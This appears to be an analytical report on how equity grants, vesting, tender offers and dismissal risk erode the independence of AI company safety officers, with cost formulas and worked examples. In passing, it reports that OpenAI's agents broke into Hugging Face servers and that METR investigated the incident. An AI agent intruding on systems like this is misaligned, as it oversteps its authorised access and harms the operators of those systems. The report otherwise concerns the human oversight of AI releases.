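# How Equity Pay and Career Dependence Threaten the Independence of AI Safety Officers

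## What makes a safety officer independent

A safety officer at an AI company is anyone, whatever their title, whose job includes judging whether a model is safe enough to train, use or release. The job is hardest when the company has just finished a new model. Customers want it, a rival has released something similar, and every month of delay costs revenue. The officer has to say whether the company may release the model, even though tests show that it gives real help with some steps of making a dangerous pathogen and fails at others.

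OpenAI's job advertisement *Program Manager, Safety* lists deployment decisions among the work of its Safety Systems team. When the company advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the duties included developing threat models (accounts of who could use a model to do harm, and how), running capability evaluations and setting risk thresholds. The person in that post therefore helps choose the test, run it and decide what counts as a pass.

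An AI safety officer works for the company that would lose revenue if the officer opposed a release. The company can also fire the officer, and it usually pays part of the officer's wages in its own shares. An officer who believes a release is unsafe therefore has a personal interest in approving it.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

In this report, a safety officer is independent if those who dislike a safety judgement cannot make the officer suffer a personal loss for giving it. An officer who loses the job for saying no did not hold an independent post, however brave the refusal was. An officer may still deserve dismissal for poor work, but the people who dislike a judgement often also decide whether it was poor work.

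Safety officers are one kind of gatekeeper, meaning anyone whose approval a company needs before it acts. Company auditors are a much older kind. Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, stresses auditors' independence from their clients "in both fact and appearance", according to an SEC statement (2022). Auditors are independent in fact when nothing has biased their judgement, and independent in appearance when an informed outsider has reason to trust that judgement.

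*Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Independence* (2024), from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, describes objectivity as an obligation to be impartial, intellectually honest and free of conflicts of interest. Outsiders can check a person's circumstances for conflicts of interest, but they can't check impartiality or honesty, which are states of mind.

The SEC (2020) explained that auditors must appear independent because investors otherwise have less confidence in the auditor's report and in the accounts. Even an accurate report is less useful if readers cannot rely on it, and the same is true of safety reports. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed in its safety policy's change log that it had finished one round of model evaluations three days late and had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities in some tests (Anthropic, 2026). It concluded that the lapses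 posed minimal risk. That may well be right, and Anthropic deserves credit for volunteering the lapses, but it was judging its own conduct, and readers have only its word that the risk was minimal.

A person can also look independent without being independent. A professor who owns no shares in the company may still go easy on it out of friendship or in the hope of keeping access to its models.

### Three questions to ask of any post

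An outsider can assess a safety officer's independence only indirectly, by asking who sets the officer's pay and what form it takes, who can dismiss the officer, and where the officer will work next.

The form of a safety officer's pay affects independence more than the amount does. Fortune's *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness'* (2025) put the salary for that post at about $550,000 a year. A cash salary, even one that large, stays the same whether a model ships in March or in May, but the value of company shares may depend on the release date.

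The power to dismiss became a practical issue around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further detail. The researchers dispute this in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, saying that they kept to the working norms of the time. Korbak's job had included talking to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as its technical contact while it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers.

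Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished a real breach or got rid of a nuisance. Either way, the post looks weak, because the company whose models the three were studying both wrote the rules of conduct and decided who had broken them. The letter is most persuasive about the effect on the people who remain. Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that was normal last month is now a ground for dismissal, everyone still there has to guess what is allowed, and cautious people will assume that less is.

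A safety officer whose pay creates no conflict of interest is still not independent if the company can easily dismiss them. Salib (2024) points out in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that most members of OpenAI's nonprofit board had no financial stake in the for-profit company, and that the board had the formal power to fire the chief executive. When the board's independent members tried to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, Altman stayed and the safety-focused members lost their seats.

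Career dependence is reliance on the overseen company, or on firms like it, for pay, promotion and the next job. The next job is the easiest of the three to overlook, and AI safety has few possible employers. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak worked at Anthropic, Wang led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for OpenAI and others. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of preparedness, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*. An earlier head of preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, took his next job within OpenAI, on a team working on healthcare applications.

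This may not always push towards leniency. A company that advertises its caution might want to hire someone with a record of blocking releases. Scandinaro's move is only weak evidence for that, since it shows demand for experienced safety staff but not necessarily for those who have blocked releases.

A safety officer who is dismissed can lose the means of doing the work as well as the pay. In May 2024, the two heads of the superalignment team, OpenAI's group for long-term safety research, resigned. Salib observed afterward that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work for a researcher seriously worried about AI risk, because it had the leading models and the resources to study them.

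Zico Kolter, who leads the safety committee of OpenAI's board, also holds a post that OpenAI does not control. He directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI already treats conflicts of interest as a risk in outside evaluators. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, includes protocols for evaluators working inside the company that cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A cooling-off period usually means a time after leaving a post during which a person may not work for, or lobby on behalf of, those they oversaw.

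### How equity pay works

Equity is pay in the form of company shares or rights to them. Suppose an officer joins a private AI company and receives 4,000 shares when investors value each share at $100. The grant is worth $400,000 on paper.

Those shares vest, meaning they become the officer's own, evenly over four years. No shares vest before the cliff, a minimum period of employment that is commonly one year. With a one-year cliff, an officer who leaves after eleven months receives no shares. After twelve months the officer owns 1,000 shares, and then gains about 83 more each month. At two years, half of the 4,000 shares have vested. If the price has risen to $250 by then, the vested and unvested halves are each worth $500,000.

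Turning vested shares into money is a separate problem, because a private company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Staff usually wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which they may sell shares to investors or back to the company. If the company lets each person sell 400 shares at $250, the officer receives $100,000 and still holds 1,600 vested shares. If the company then lists on the stock market, a lock-up normally prevents insiders from selling for a period, often about six months. If the price fell from $250 to $150 during the lock-up, the officer's remaining vested shares would lose $160,000 in value before the officer could sell them.

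A nondisparagement clause is a contractual promise not to criticise a company, even truthfully. An officer who resigns because the company skipped a safety test could breach the clause by telling a newspaper about the skipped test.

### Wealth and conditional wealth

It is tempting to conclude that rich safety officers are compromised and modestly paid ones are not. That gets the mechanism wrong.

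Suppose two officers each count $1 million in wealth. The first has it in the bank. The second is the officer from the example at the two-year mark, before any sale, with $500,000 in vested shares and $500,000 in unvested shares. If the company dismisses the first officer, they lose future salary but can live on the $1 million for years. If it dismisses the second, they also lose the unvested $500,000 immediately. The other $500,000 depends on the share price, which a public warning might lower, and on the company's next tender offer. Money in the bank can make an officer freer to object, but wealth that depends on staying or on the share price discourages objection.

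Most senior staff have some wealth at risk and some that is safe, so it is useful to compare the two. A $500,000 loss is two and a half times the savings of someone with $200,000, but a fortieth of the savings of someone with $20 million. An early employee who has already sold a lot of stock may be the most independent person involved in a release decision, and a recent hire with a large unvested grant the least. Paying officers less would therefore not in itself make them more independent. Paying them in money that is theirs once they receive it would help more.

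### Deliberate trades and drift

Corruption is the obvious way for money to influence a safety officer's decision. An officer who believes a model is dangerous knowingly approves its release to get the payout.

Drift is harder to catch because there is no moment of decision. An officer with a stake in release sees a bad test result, wonders whether the test was faulty, and orders a rerun, but doesn't question a good result. Each rerun is defensible because tests are sometimes faulty, and the officer has told no lies and would sincerely deny that money played any part. If a test flags a dangerous model 70 per cent of the time, an officer who accepts the first result lets that model through 30 per cent of the time. An officer who reruns every bad result once and accepts the second answer lets it through 51 per cent of the time, if the two runs are independent (the original 30, plus 30 per cent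 of the remaining 70).

Drift requires discretion, and AI safety decisions involve a lot of it. When Anthropic determined in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, it added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Threats of punishment can deter a deliberate trade, but they probably do much less to prevent drift, because people don't notice it in themselves. Removing the financial interest addresses both problems.

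### Who holds these posts now

OpenAI's safety leadership titles changed repeatedly during 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported in July that Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain would be interim head of safety systems. By 18 August OpenAI was calling Jain "our head of safety" and said that its leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. OpenAI was responding to a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, though nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible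 for the separate risks.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Officer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to appointing one in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, and kept that commitment through version 2.2. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in October 2024. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, which reached version 3.4 in July 2026 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Its public page about the policy does not name the current officer. A co-founder in this role is harder to dismiss than any employee, but probably holds far more equity.

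Google DeepMind has spread safety oversight across committees. In April 2025 it described an artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety council led by Shane Legg, a co-founder and its chief AGI scientist. A second council, which reviewed projects against the company's principles, was co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior director. The parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, so staff can sell vested shares without a tender offer. But Ibrahim's main job was helping to run the organisation whose projects her council reviewed.

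Apart from Kolter, who also has a university post, all of these people work only for the company they judge. In early October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, the head of transparency work within OpenAI's safety team, had resigned and had argued in an Atlantic article that AI companies should be run like nuclear plants. At Naval Reactors, the US government office responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion plants, headquarters engineers are on the government payroll and set the standards for all the work, according to the Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy*. The office's representatives monitor that work on site at the laboratories, shipyards and prime contractors, and the contractors do not employ them.

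## How equity pay gives a safety officer a stake in release

A safety officer at an AI company usually owns equity in it and can lose much of that equity by leaving. An engineer at Naval Reactors, by contrast, draws a government salary that does not depend on a contractor's share price.

### What a grant contains

AI companies mostly grant equity as stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option is a right to buy one share at a fixed price, called the strike price, which the company normally sets at the share's estimated value on the day of the grant. The holder profits only if the share price later rises above the strike price. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, its employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average strike price of $2.91, while new investors paid $83 a share, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*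 (Cameron, 2026). An employee with 100,000 options at that average strike price could buy shares worth $8.3 million for $291,000.

People who join late get a much higher strike price, which makes their options more sensitive to bad news. Suppose the share price is $83 and an officer's strike price is $60, so each option would yield $23 today. A 5 per cent fall in the share price cuts that gain by $4.15, or 18 per cent. A colleague with the $2.91 strike price also loses $4.15 per option, but that is only 5 per cent of a gain of about $80.

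A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the holder one share once certain conditions are met. The holder pays no strike price, so the unit keeps some value unless the share becomes worthless. The usual condition is staying at the company for a set time. Private companies often add a second condition, a stock market listing or a sale of the company, partly because the holder owes income tax when the shares arrive and needs to sell some to pay it. Gerut (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders had 639,500 units due to vest after the listing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, also have units that vest every quarter over several years, as long as they stay at the company.

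Until OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its for-profit arm capped what investors could earn and gave staff profit participation units instead of ordinary stock. These units were rights to a share of the arm's future profits. There were no profits to share, so in practice a unit was worth whatever an outside investor would pay for it in an organised sale. The arm is now a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns, and it has ordinary stock.

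Anyone who leaves normally loses the unvested part of all of these, whether they resign or the company dismisses them. But only an officer who resigns can wait for the next batch of shares to vest before leaving.

An officer who leaves keeps any shares they already own. Vested options are easier to lose, because many plans give a leaver only a short time, often 90 days, to exercise them by paying the strike price. At a private company, the officer may need a large sum in cash to buy shares that have no market, and may also owe tax on the paper gain. Restricted stock units that have met the time condition but still require a listing to vest may survive a departure or expire, depending on the plan.

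An officer who is dismissed can also lose more equity than one who resigns. Many plans cancel even vested options if the company dismisses the holder "for cause", which means serious misconduct as the plan defines it. Those definitions often cover breaches of confidentiality, which is close to what OpenAI alleged against the three safety researchers it fired. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers also put vested profit units at risk for any departing employee who refused to sign a nondisparagement agreement.

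### What the posts pay

OpenAI's job posting *Head of Preparedness* offers a base salary of $555,000 plus "generous equity" of an unstated amount. The person hired must make sure that test results "directly inform launch decisions". The job is at-will, so OpenAI can end it at any time and also reserves the right to change base pay and other compensation in response to "team or company results", among other things.

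OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Fortune (2026) repeated. That is 2.7 times the head of preparedness's salary. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts the average at about 34 times what big technology companies typically paid before they went public. It puts OpenAI's total stock pay at 46 per cent of revenue, compared with an average of about 6 per cent at 18 technology companies.

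A few star researchers pull up the average, so it is a poor guide to the pay for any one post. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers. Still, four years of stock at the average rate would come to $6 million, and a senior safety post might well include that much.

Holdings at Anthropic are larger because its share price has risen so much. Cameron cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million each after the listing, and that 600 early employees had more than $100 million. The company had about 5,300 staff at the end of September. The estimates come from a model, not payroll records, but unless they are badly wrong, $10 million is not an unusual holding there.

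The sums are much larger for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a post that two of its co-founders have held. They would vary little from founder to founder, since Gerut found that each owns between 231 million and 244 million shares. Each founder's stake was worth $14 billion a month before the listing, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026), and about $20 billion at the listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026). The Amodeis, the only founders whose pay Anthropic itemises, each earn a salary of $1.4 million, and the company says that it pays all seven equally.

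All seven founders have pledged to give 80 per cent of their stock to philanthropy, though the pledges aren't legally binding. A founder who keeps the pledge has a personal stake of roughly $4 billion rather than $20 billion. That founder may also care a lot about how much the charities receive, so the pledge weakens the founder's interest in a high share price but doesn't remove it.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, this officer is responsible for approving deployment decisions. The officer and the chief executive, who is another founder, together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

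Yet the same policy bars outside reviewers of the company's risk reports, and everyone above them in their own organisation, from holding any financial interest in Anthropic. The trust, which elects a majority of the board, is also meant to consist of "financially disinterested trustees", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to list its shares. Anthropic evidently thinks that owning its shares could distort someone's judgement of its models, but it doesn't apply the reviewers' rule to the two people who make the decision.

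### The cost of blocking a release

A rough calculation shows how much of this an officer puts at risk by saying no. Take someone with $10 million in equity (E), of which $6 million has not vested (U). The officer expects that blocking the release would lower the share price by 5 per cent (d) and bring a 10 per cent chance of dismissal (q). Dismissal would cost $0.5 million in lost wages (W), about eleven months of the head of preparedness's salary. It would also make the vested shares worth 20 per cent less to the officer (k), because a private company can leave former staff out of its share sales. The expected cost of blocking, C, is then:

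C = dE + q(1 − d)U + qk(1 − d)(E − U) + qW

The term dE is the fall in the share price. It applies to every share, vested or not, whether or not the officer keeps the job, and 5 per cent of $10 million is $500,000. The remaining terms contain q because they apply only if the company dismisses the officer. The officer would then lose the unvested shares, already down 5 per cent to $5.7 million, which adds 10 per cent of that amount, or $570,000. The vested shares, now worth $3.8 million, would lose a further fifth of their value to the officer, which adds 10 per cent of $760,000, or $76,000. Lost wages add $50,000.

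The total is $1,196,000. For an officer with the same wage and no equity, the cost is only the last term, $50,000. In this invented example, equity makes the same decision about 24 times as costly.

The officer would lose the $500,000 even if nobody punished them and the chief executive sincerely thanked them for their candour. An absolute guarantee against dismissal would prevent the other $696,000 loss but not this one.

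C depends heavily on the chance of dismissal, which is the hardest input to estimate. At 1 per cent, C falls to about $570,000, and at 50 per cent it rises to nearly $4 million. The discount on vested shares matters much less. At a listed company it should be close to zero once the lock-up has ended, which lowers C only to $1.12 million.

A founder's financial incentive comes from the share price alone. Nearly all of the stake has vested, and dismissal is unlikely because the seven founders jointly control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A 5 per cent fall in the share price would reduce the value of a $20 billion holding by $1 billion.

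### Does a stake make people careful?

Shareholders also lose if a model causes a disaster. An officer with $10 million in company equity would lose it all if a release ruined the company, while an officer on a flat salary could find another job. On this view, equity gives safety staff a reason to be cautious, and a company should want them to hold a lot of it.

The argument is sound but incomplete, and we can test it with the same numbers. Let r be the chance that the release causes a disaster that wipes out the company's shares, and suppose that blocking the release would prevent it. Approval then carries an expected loss of rE. The officer is better off financially by blocking only when rE is greater than C, that is, when r is greater than C/E. For the officer above, C is $1.196 million and E is $10 million, so r must be greater than about 12 per cent.

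The public would not accept this risk. An officer who approved ten releases, each just under the threshold, would have about a 72 per cent chance of approving at least one that led to disaster. By comparison, US nuclear regulators use a benchmark of about one chance in 10,000 per year that a reactor suffers severe core damage.

The threshold moves with the officer's circumstances, though it stays high in every version where caution lowers the share price by 5 per cent:

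| Officer | Cost of blocking (C) | Chance of disaster at which blocking pays (C ÷ E) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million in equity, $6 million of it unvested | $1.20 million | 12.0% |
| Recent hire with $6 million, all unvested | $0.92 million | 15.3% |
| $10 million, all vested | $0.74 million | 7.4% |
| $10 million, no chance of dismissal | $0.50 million | 5.0% |
| $100 million, $60 million of it unvested | $11.51 million | 11.5% |

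Making the equity grant ten times larger lowers the threshold only from 12.0 to 11.5 per cent. The officer has ten times as much to lose in a disaster, but almost everything they lose by blocking is multiplied too. Even an officer whom nobody can dismiss needs a 5 per cent chance of ruin before they gain by blocking, because their threshold is the expected fall in the share price. A founder's threshold is much the same.

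The calculation also assumes that a disaster destroys the company, which favours the argument. Many serious harms wouldn't. If a model helped criminals shut down several hospitals and the scandal cut the share price by a tenth, our officer would lose $1 million. That is less than blocking would cost, so the officer would be financially better off allowing the release even if the harm were certain. Shares also can't fall below zero, so the officer would lose the same $10 million in a catastrophe that cost the world $10 trillion as in one that only bankrupted the company.

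An officer without equity has hardly more financial reason to be careful than one with it. If a disaster closed the company, that officer would lose the same wages as in a dismissal, so blocking a release makes financial sense only when disaster is more likely than dismissal, which in this example means above 10 per cent.

A flat salary makes it easier for a safety officer to afford to act on conscience. Suppose test results suggest a 1 per cent chance of ruin. The officer with $10 million in equity has a $100,000 financial reason to block the release and a $1.196 million reason not to, so blocking it costs about $1.1 million on balance. Without equity, it costs less than $50,000. Many decent people would give up $50,000 to prevent a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, but far fewer would give up $1.1 million. I suspect that most of the rest would find some reason to think the test was faulty.

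### What the calculation leaves out

Some of the omitted factors favour blocking, such as the officer's own life and any children they may have. US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. If the disaster would kill the officer, adding that to the $10 million of equity lowers the threshold for blocking from 12 to about 5 per cent. The next employer may also value a reputation for integrity, in which case lost wages overstate the damage to the officer.

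Other omissions push the opposite way. The officer's colleagues also own shares. Cameron put the equity of Anthropic's employees at close to a quarter of a trillion dollars at the listing price, so a 5 per cent fall would cost them around $12 billion in total. An officer who caused that loss would still have to work with them. The officer might also suffer the personal consequences of a block without stopping the release. If there is an even chance that management overrules the block, the threshold in the main example rises to about 19 per cent, even allowing for the fact that an overruled block does not hurt the share price.

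The largest uncertainty is d, because investors may like caution. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. If a block raised the price by 7 per cent, the officer in the main example would gain $700,000 on the shares. C would fall from $1.2 million to about $78,000, so equity would no longer be much of an obstacle.

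One morning's trading is weak evidence. Rumours had spread over the previous weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, and some buyers may have been responding to those. Amodei's post also proposed rules that would slow the company's rivals. Anthropic's share price was already volatile. On its first day of trading, it opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, a fall of 13 per cent.

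The announcement also differed from a safety officer's veto. The chief executive chose the delay, called it proactive, and presented it as part of a plan. If investors heard that an officer had stopped a finished model because it failed a test, they would learn that the model had a fault the company had not caught earlier, and I expect they would be less pleased. Still, the episode is evidence that delay does not always cost shareholders money, and a company that wants its officers to feel free to object has good reason to encourage favorable reactions like this one.

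### Staff who acted against their holdings

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months as a researcher and warned publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that equity at Anthropic starts to vest after six months, so Coxon left two months before any of his would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her.

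This is evidence against a crude version of the argument about equity. Coxon knew he was giving up his entire grant, and he could have waited. If it vested evenly over four years, two more months would have secured an eighth of it, at about the time Anthropic listed. Mills contrasts him with researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested.

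He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Nobody at Anthropic could take that wealth away, as one would expect of someone who can afford to quit. The equity may also have made his stand more costly, because he went on to campaign for an industry-wide slowdown, which could reduce the value of his OpenAI shares.

Coxon's case has less to do with release decisions than the publicity suggests. He was a researcher with no reported power over releases, and he did not have to block a particular model and then keep working at the company. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. Resignations can also make the problem worse. If the people who care least about their equity are the ones who leave, the safety staff who remain will be more influenced by theirs. According to Curi,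 several colleagues endorsed Coxon's concerns while still employed at Anthropic, which is in some ways more encouraging than his resignation because they had shares to lose and stayed.

In July, a much larger group of more than 1,100 AI company employees had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Many of them must have held valuable equity, yet they publicly supported a policy that might slow their employers' growth. This is evidence against the view that equity keeps employees silent.

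But signing cost each of them very little. They asked for action across the whole industry, which need not make any one firm lose its lead, so they had little reason to expect their own company's shares to fall relative to a rival's. They also asked for tools to slow development, a milder request than an immediate slowdown. And a company would find it hard to dismiss hundreds of people for signing the same letter. If a signatory with the holdings in the main example expected a 0.5 per cent fall in the share price and a one-in-a-thousand chance of dismissal, the expected cost would be about $57,000, close to what an officer with no equity loses by acting alone to block a release.

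Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that, as of October, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators in its offices but would not otherwise limit the pace of development on its own, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI. Its six-week delay a month later shows that it will sometimes act alone, at least briefly. The filing suggests that its leaders think a long delay would be expensive, and a safety officer who owns shares has reason to think so too.

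The signatories also included people whom AI companies can't easily replace. Curi describes elite researchers with favourable vesting schedules and enormous leverage over their employers. OpenAI staff say they helped shift the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, and its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. These researchers have leverage because they can build better models. A safety officer whose main skill is finding problems in those models has less leverage, and loses it faster because each refusal delays a product that the rest of the company wants to sell.

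## How tender offers and lock-ups control when staff get cash

The cost formula discounted a dismissed officer's vested shares by a fifth because a private company decides who can sell its shares for cash and when.

In May 2026, six months before its listing, Anthropic warned that any transfer of its stock without the board's approval was void. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) reported that the warning named eight trading platforms, including Hiive and Forge. Anthropic might not recognise a purchase of an employee's shares on such a platform, so a careful buyer would pay little or stay away. A bank that accepted the shares as security for a loan would face the same risk.

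Companies have ordinary reasons for these restrictions, such as keeping competitors from becoming shareholders. But because of the restrictions, an officer who resigns with $3 million in vested shares and $60,000 in the bank has to live on the $60,000 until the company next arranges a sale.

### A tender offer from start to finish

In December 2024 OpenAI arranged for its staff to sell up to $1.6 billion of stock to SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. Goldman (2024) described the terms in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*.

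SoftBank offered $210 a share, which matched the $157 billion valuation investors had put on OpenAI in October. Staff had until 24 December to decide how many shares to sell, if any, but they could not negotiate the price.

OpenAI invited only people who had received their stock units more than two years earlier to sell. About 400 current and former employees qualified, at a company with more than 2,000 staff. A safety officer who had joined in 2023 could not sell any units, even if a quarter of the grant had vested.

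Each person could offer up to $10 million of vested stock. The eligible stock came to $2 billion, so if everyone offered all of it, $400 million would have no buyer. Under OpenAI's rules, former employees would bear that whole shortfall. Current staff could sell up to the full $10 million, while OpenAI assured former staff of only $2 million each.

Suppose that 60 former employees each offered to sell $10 million of equity and current staff offered the other $1.4 billion. Current staff would sell all of theirs, leaving $200 million for the former employees, or about $3.3 million each. If OpenAI had cut everyone back by the same percentage, each former employee would have sold $8 million.

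People who could not sell kept their shares and did well in this case, because OpenAI's valuation had risen more than fivefold by August 2026, but they could not have known in 2024 that it would. Someone who has just given up a salary also needs cash more than someone who still has one, and unsold shares give a former employee who criticizes the company a financial reason to hold back.

### OpenAI's rules before and after June 2024

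The SoftBank terms were more generous than OpenAI's earlier ones. OpenAI held its first three tender offers in mid-2021, between April and June 2023, and between November 2023 and March 2024, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars*. Former staff typically sold months after current staff. In at least two of these offers, each former employee could sell no more than $2 million in shares, while the limit for current employees was $10 million.

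OpenAI told employees that it would try to hold a round about once a year. At that pace, and with a steady share price, a current employee with $10 million in vested units could sell them all in one round. A former employee with the same amount would have needed five rounds, spread over about four years.

Former staff who had joined a competitor could not take part in the tender offer. They had to sell through separate deals with OpenAI or investors it had approved. Safety researchers often move between AI companies, so this rule was likely to affect many of them.

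OpenAI explained the arrangement in an internal document seen by CNBC. It said the law required it to give everyone in a tender offer the same information, which in earlier rounds had included unannounced details of its dealings with Microsoft. That is a fair reason to exclude a rival's employees. OpenAI also said that dealing with current staff first avoided delays. This could explain why former staff sold later, but not why someone who had left for a university could sell only a fifth as much as current staff.

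The rules also left OpenAI a lot of discretion. To take part, former employees had to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI", and under the exit papers, anyone who refused to sign would lose access to future sales. In late May 2024, one former employee wrote to ask under what circumstances, if any, the company would exclude people from tender offers. He had received no answer when CNBC published its report in June. OpenAI said it was replying to individual inquiries and had offered all eligible current and former staff the same price, regardless of where they worked or what they had signed.

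That may be true, but a former employee deciding whether to speak to a journalist needed to know what OpenAI would do at the next sale. Without an answer, the cautious choice was to keep quiet until that sale closed, and then to keep quiet again until the following one did.

OpenAI also ran donation rounds, in which current employees could give some of their vested equity to charity and gain a tax benefit. According to internal messages, future rounds would probably be for "active employees only". A safety researcher who plans to give most of the money away may care little about a personal payout, but leaving could still reduce what the charity gets.

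OpenAI changed course later in June 2024. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* reported that current and former staff would have the same sales limit and that people at competitors could join the official tender offers. The main exception was that current employees would still come first if staff wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy. The new document did not mention donation rounds.

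The SoftBank sale came six months later. Goldman noted that Dario and Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, seemed to qualify for it if they still owned OpenAI shares. Under the old rules they would have had to sell separately. But equal limits help former staff only when there are enough buyers, and that sale might not have had enough.

The sums then grew quickly. In October 2025, OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion, with a reported limit of $30 million per person. OpenAI had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion, and the total fell short evidently because many employees preferred to keep their stock, not because there were too few buyers.

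In August 2026 OpenAI spent about $7 billion of its own money buying shares from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion. 李 wrote in *IPO前再套现*, a report for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the company had been planning the purchase since it raised $122 billion in March. A company that buys the shares itself doesn't need to find an investor, and it controls every term of the sale.

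The large sales probably made some long-serving OpenAI staff more independent, but did not help colleagues who had joined too recently to have anything to sell.

### The sale that was pending in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. At the time, OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back by 22 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported in February that the sale, which OpenAI had planned for 2023, had gone ahead at the same valuation.

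Employees with vested units had a financial reason to want Altman back. For a long-serving employee, several million dollars depended on the outcome of that weekend. The valuation was roughly three times that of the round earlier in 2023, and no investor would pay it for a company whose staff were leaving.

But the sale can't explain all the signatures. OpenAI had about 375 employees in January 2023. Even if all of them stayed until November and signed, at least 325 signatures came from people who had joined during the year. With a typical one-year cliff, those people would have had nothing to sell. They did have unvested grants that would be worth far less if the company collapsed, which may have given them another financial reason to sign.

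Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, said on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that employees had a mixture of motives for backing his return. Some were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer, she said, while others loved their team or did not want to lose their jobs. Staff had heard that the company would collapse unless Altman returned. She said people were also afraid to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against others. Toner lost her board seat in the affair, so she has a reason to prefer explanations that don't involve the board's own mistakes, but even she did not attribute the staff's support to money alone.

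OpenAI's employees could have revolted even with no share sale pending, because the board had badly misjudged them and had given them good reason to distrust it. It told them almost nothing about why it had dismissed their chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director who had voted for the dismissal, then signed the staff letter. He testified in 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

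Peer pressure makes the later signatures especially hard to interpret. Once most colleagues had signed, anyone who refused risked being left at a nearly empty company, or working for a reinstated Altman as one of the few who had not supported him. Signing was therefore the safe choice even for an employee who disliked Altman but wanted to keep the job.

The sale was probably one of several motives, and strongest among long-serving staff, who had the most vested units and the most influence over newer colleagues. Although the board had not dismissed Altman over the safety of a particular model, a safety officer who blocked an important release that month could have endangered the same sale, and would have had far less formal power than the board to withstand colleagues' anger. An officer who raises a problem shortly before a tender offer may cost colleagues cash they expect within weeks.

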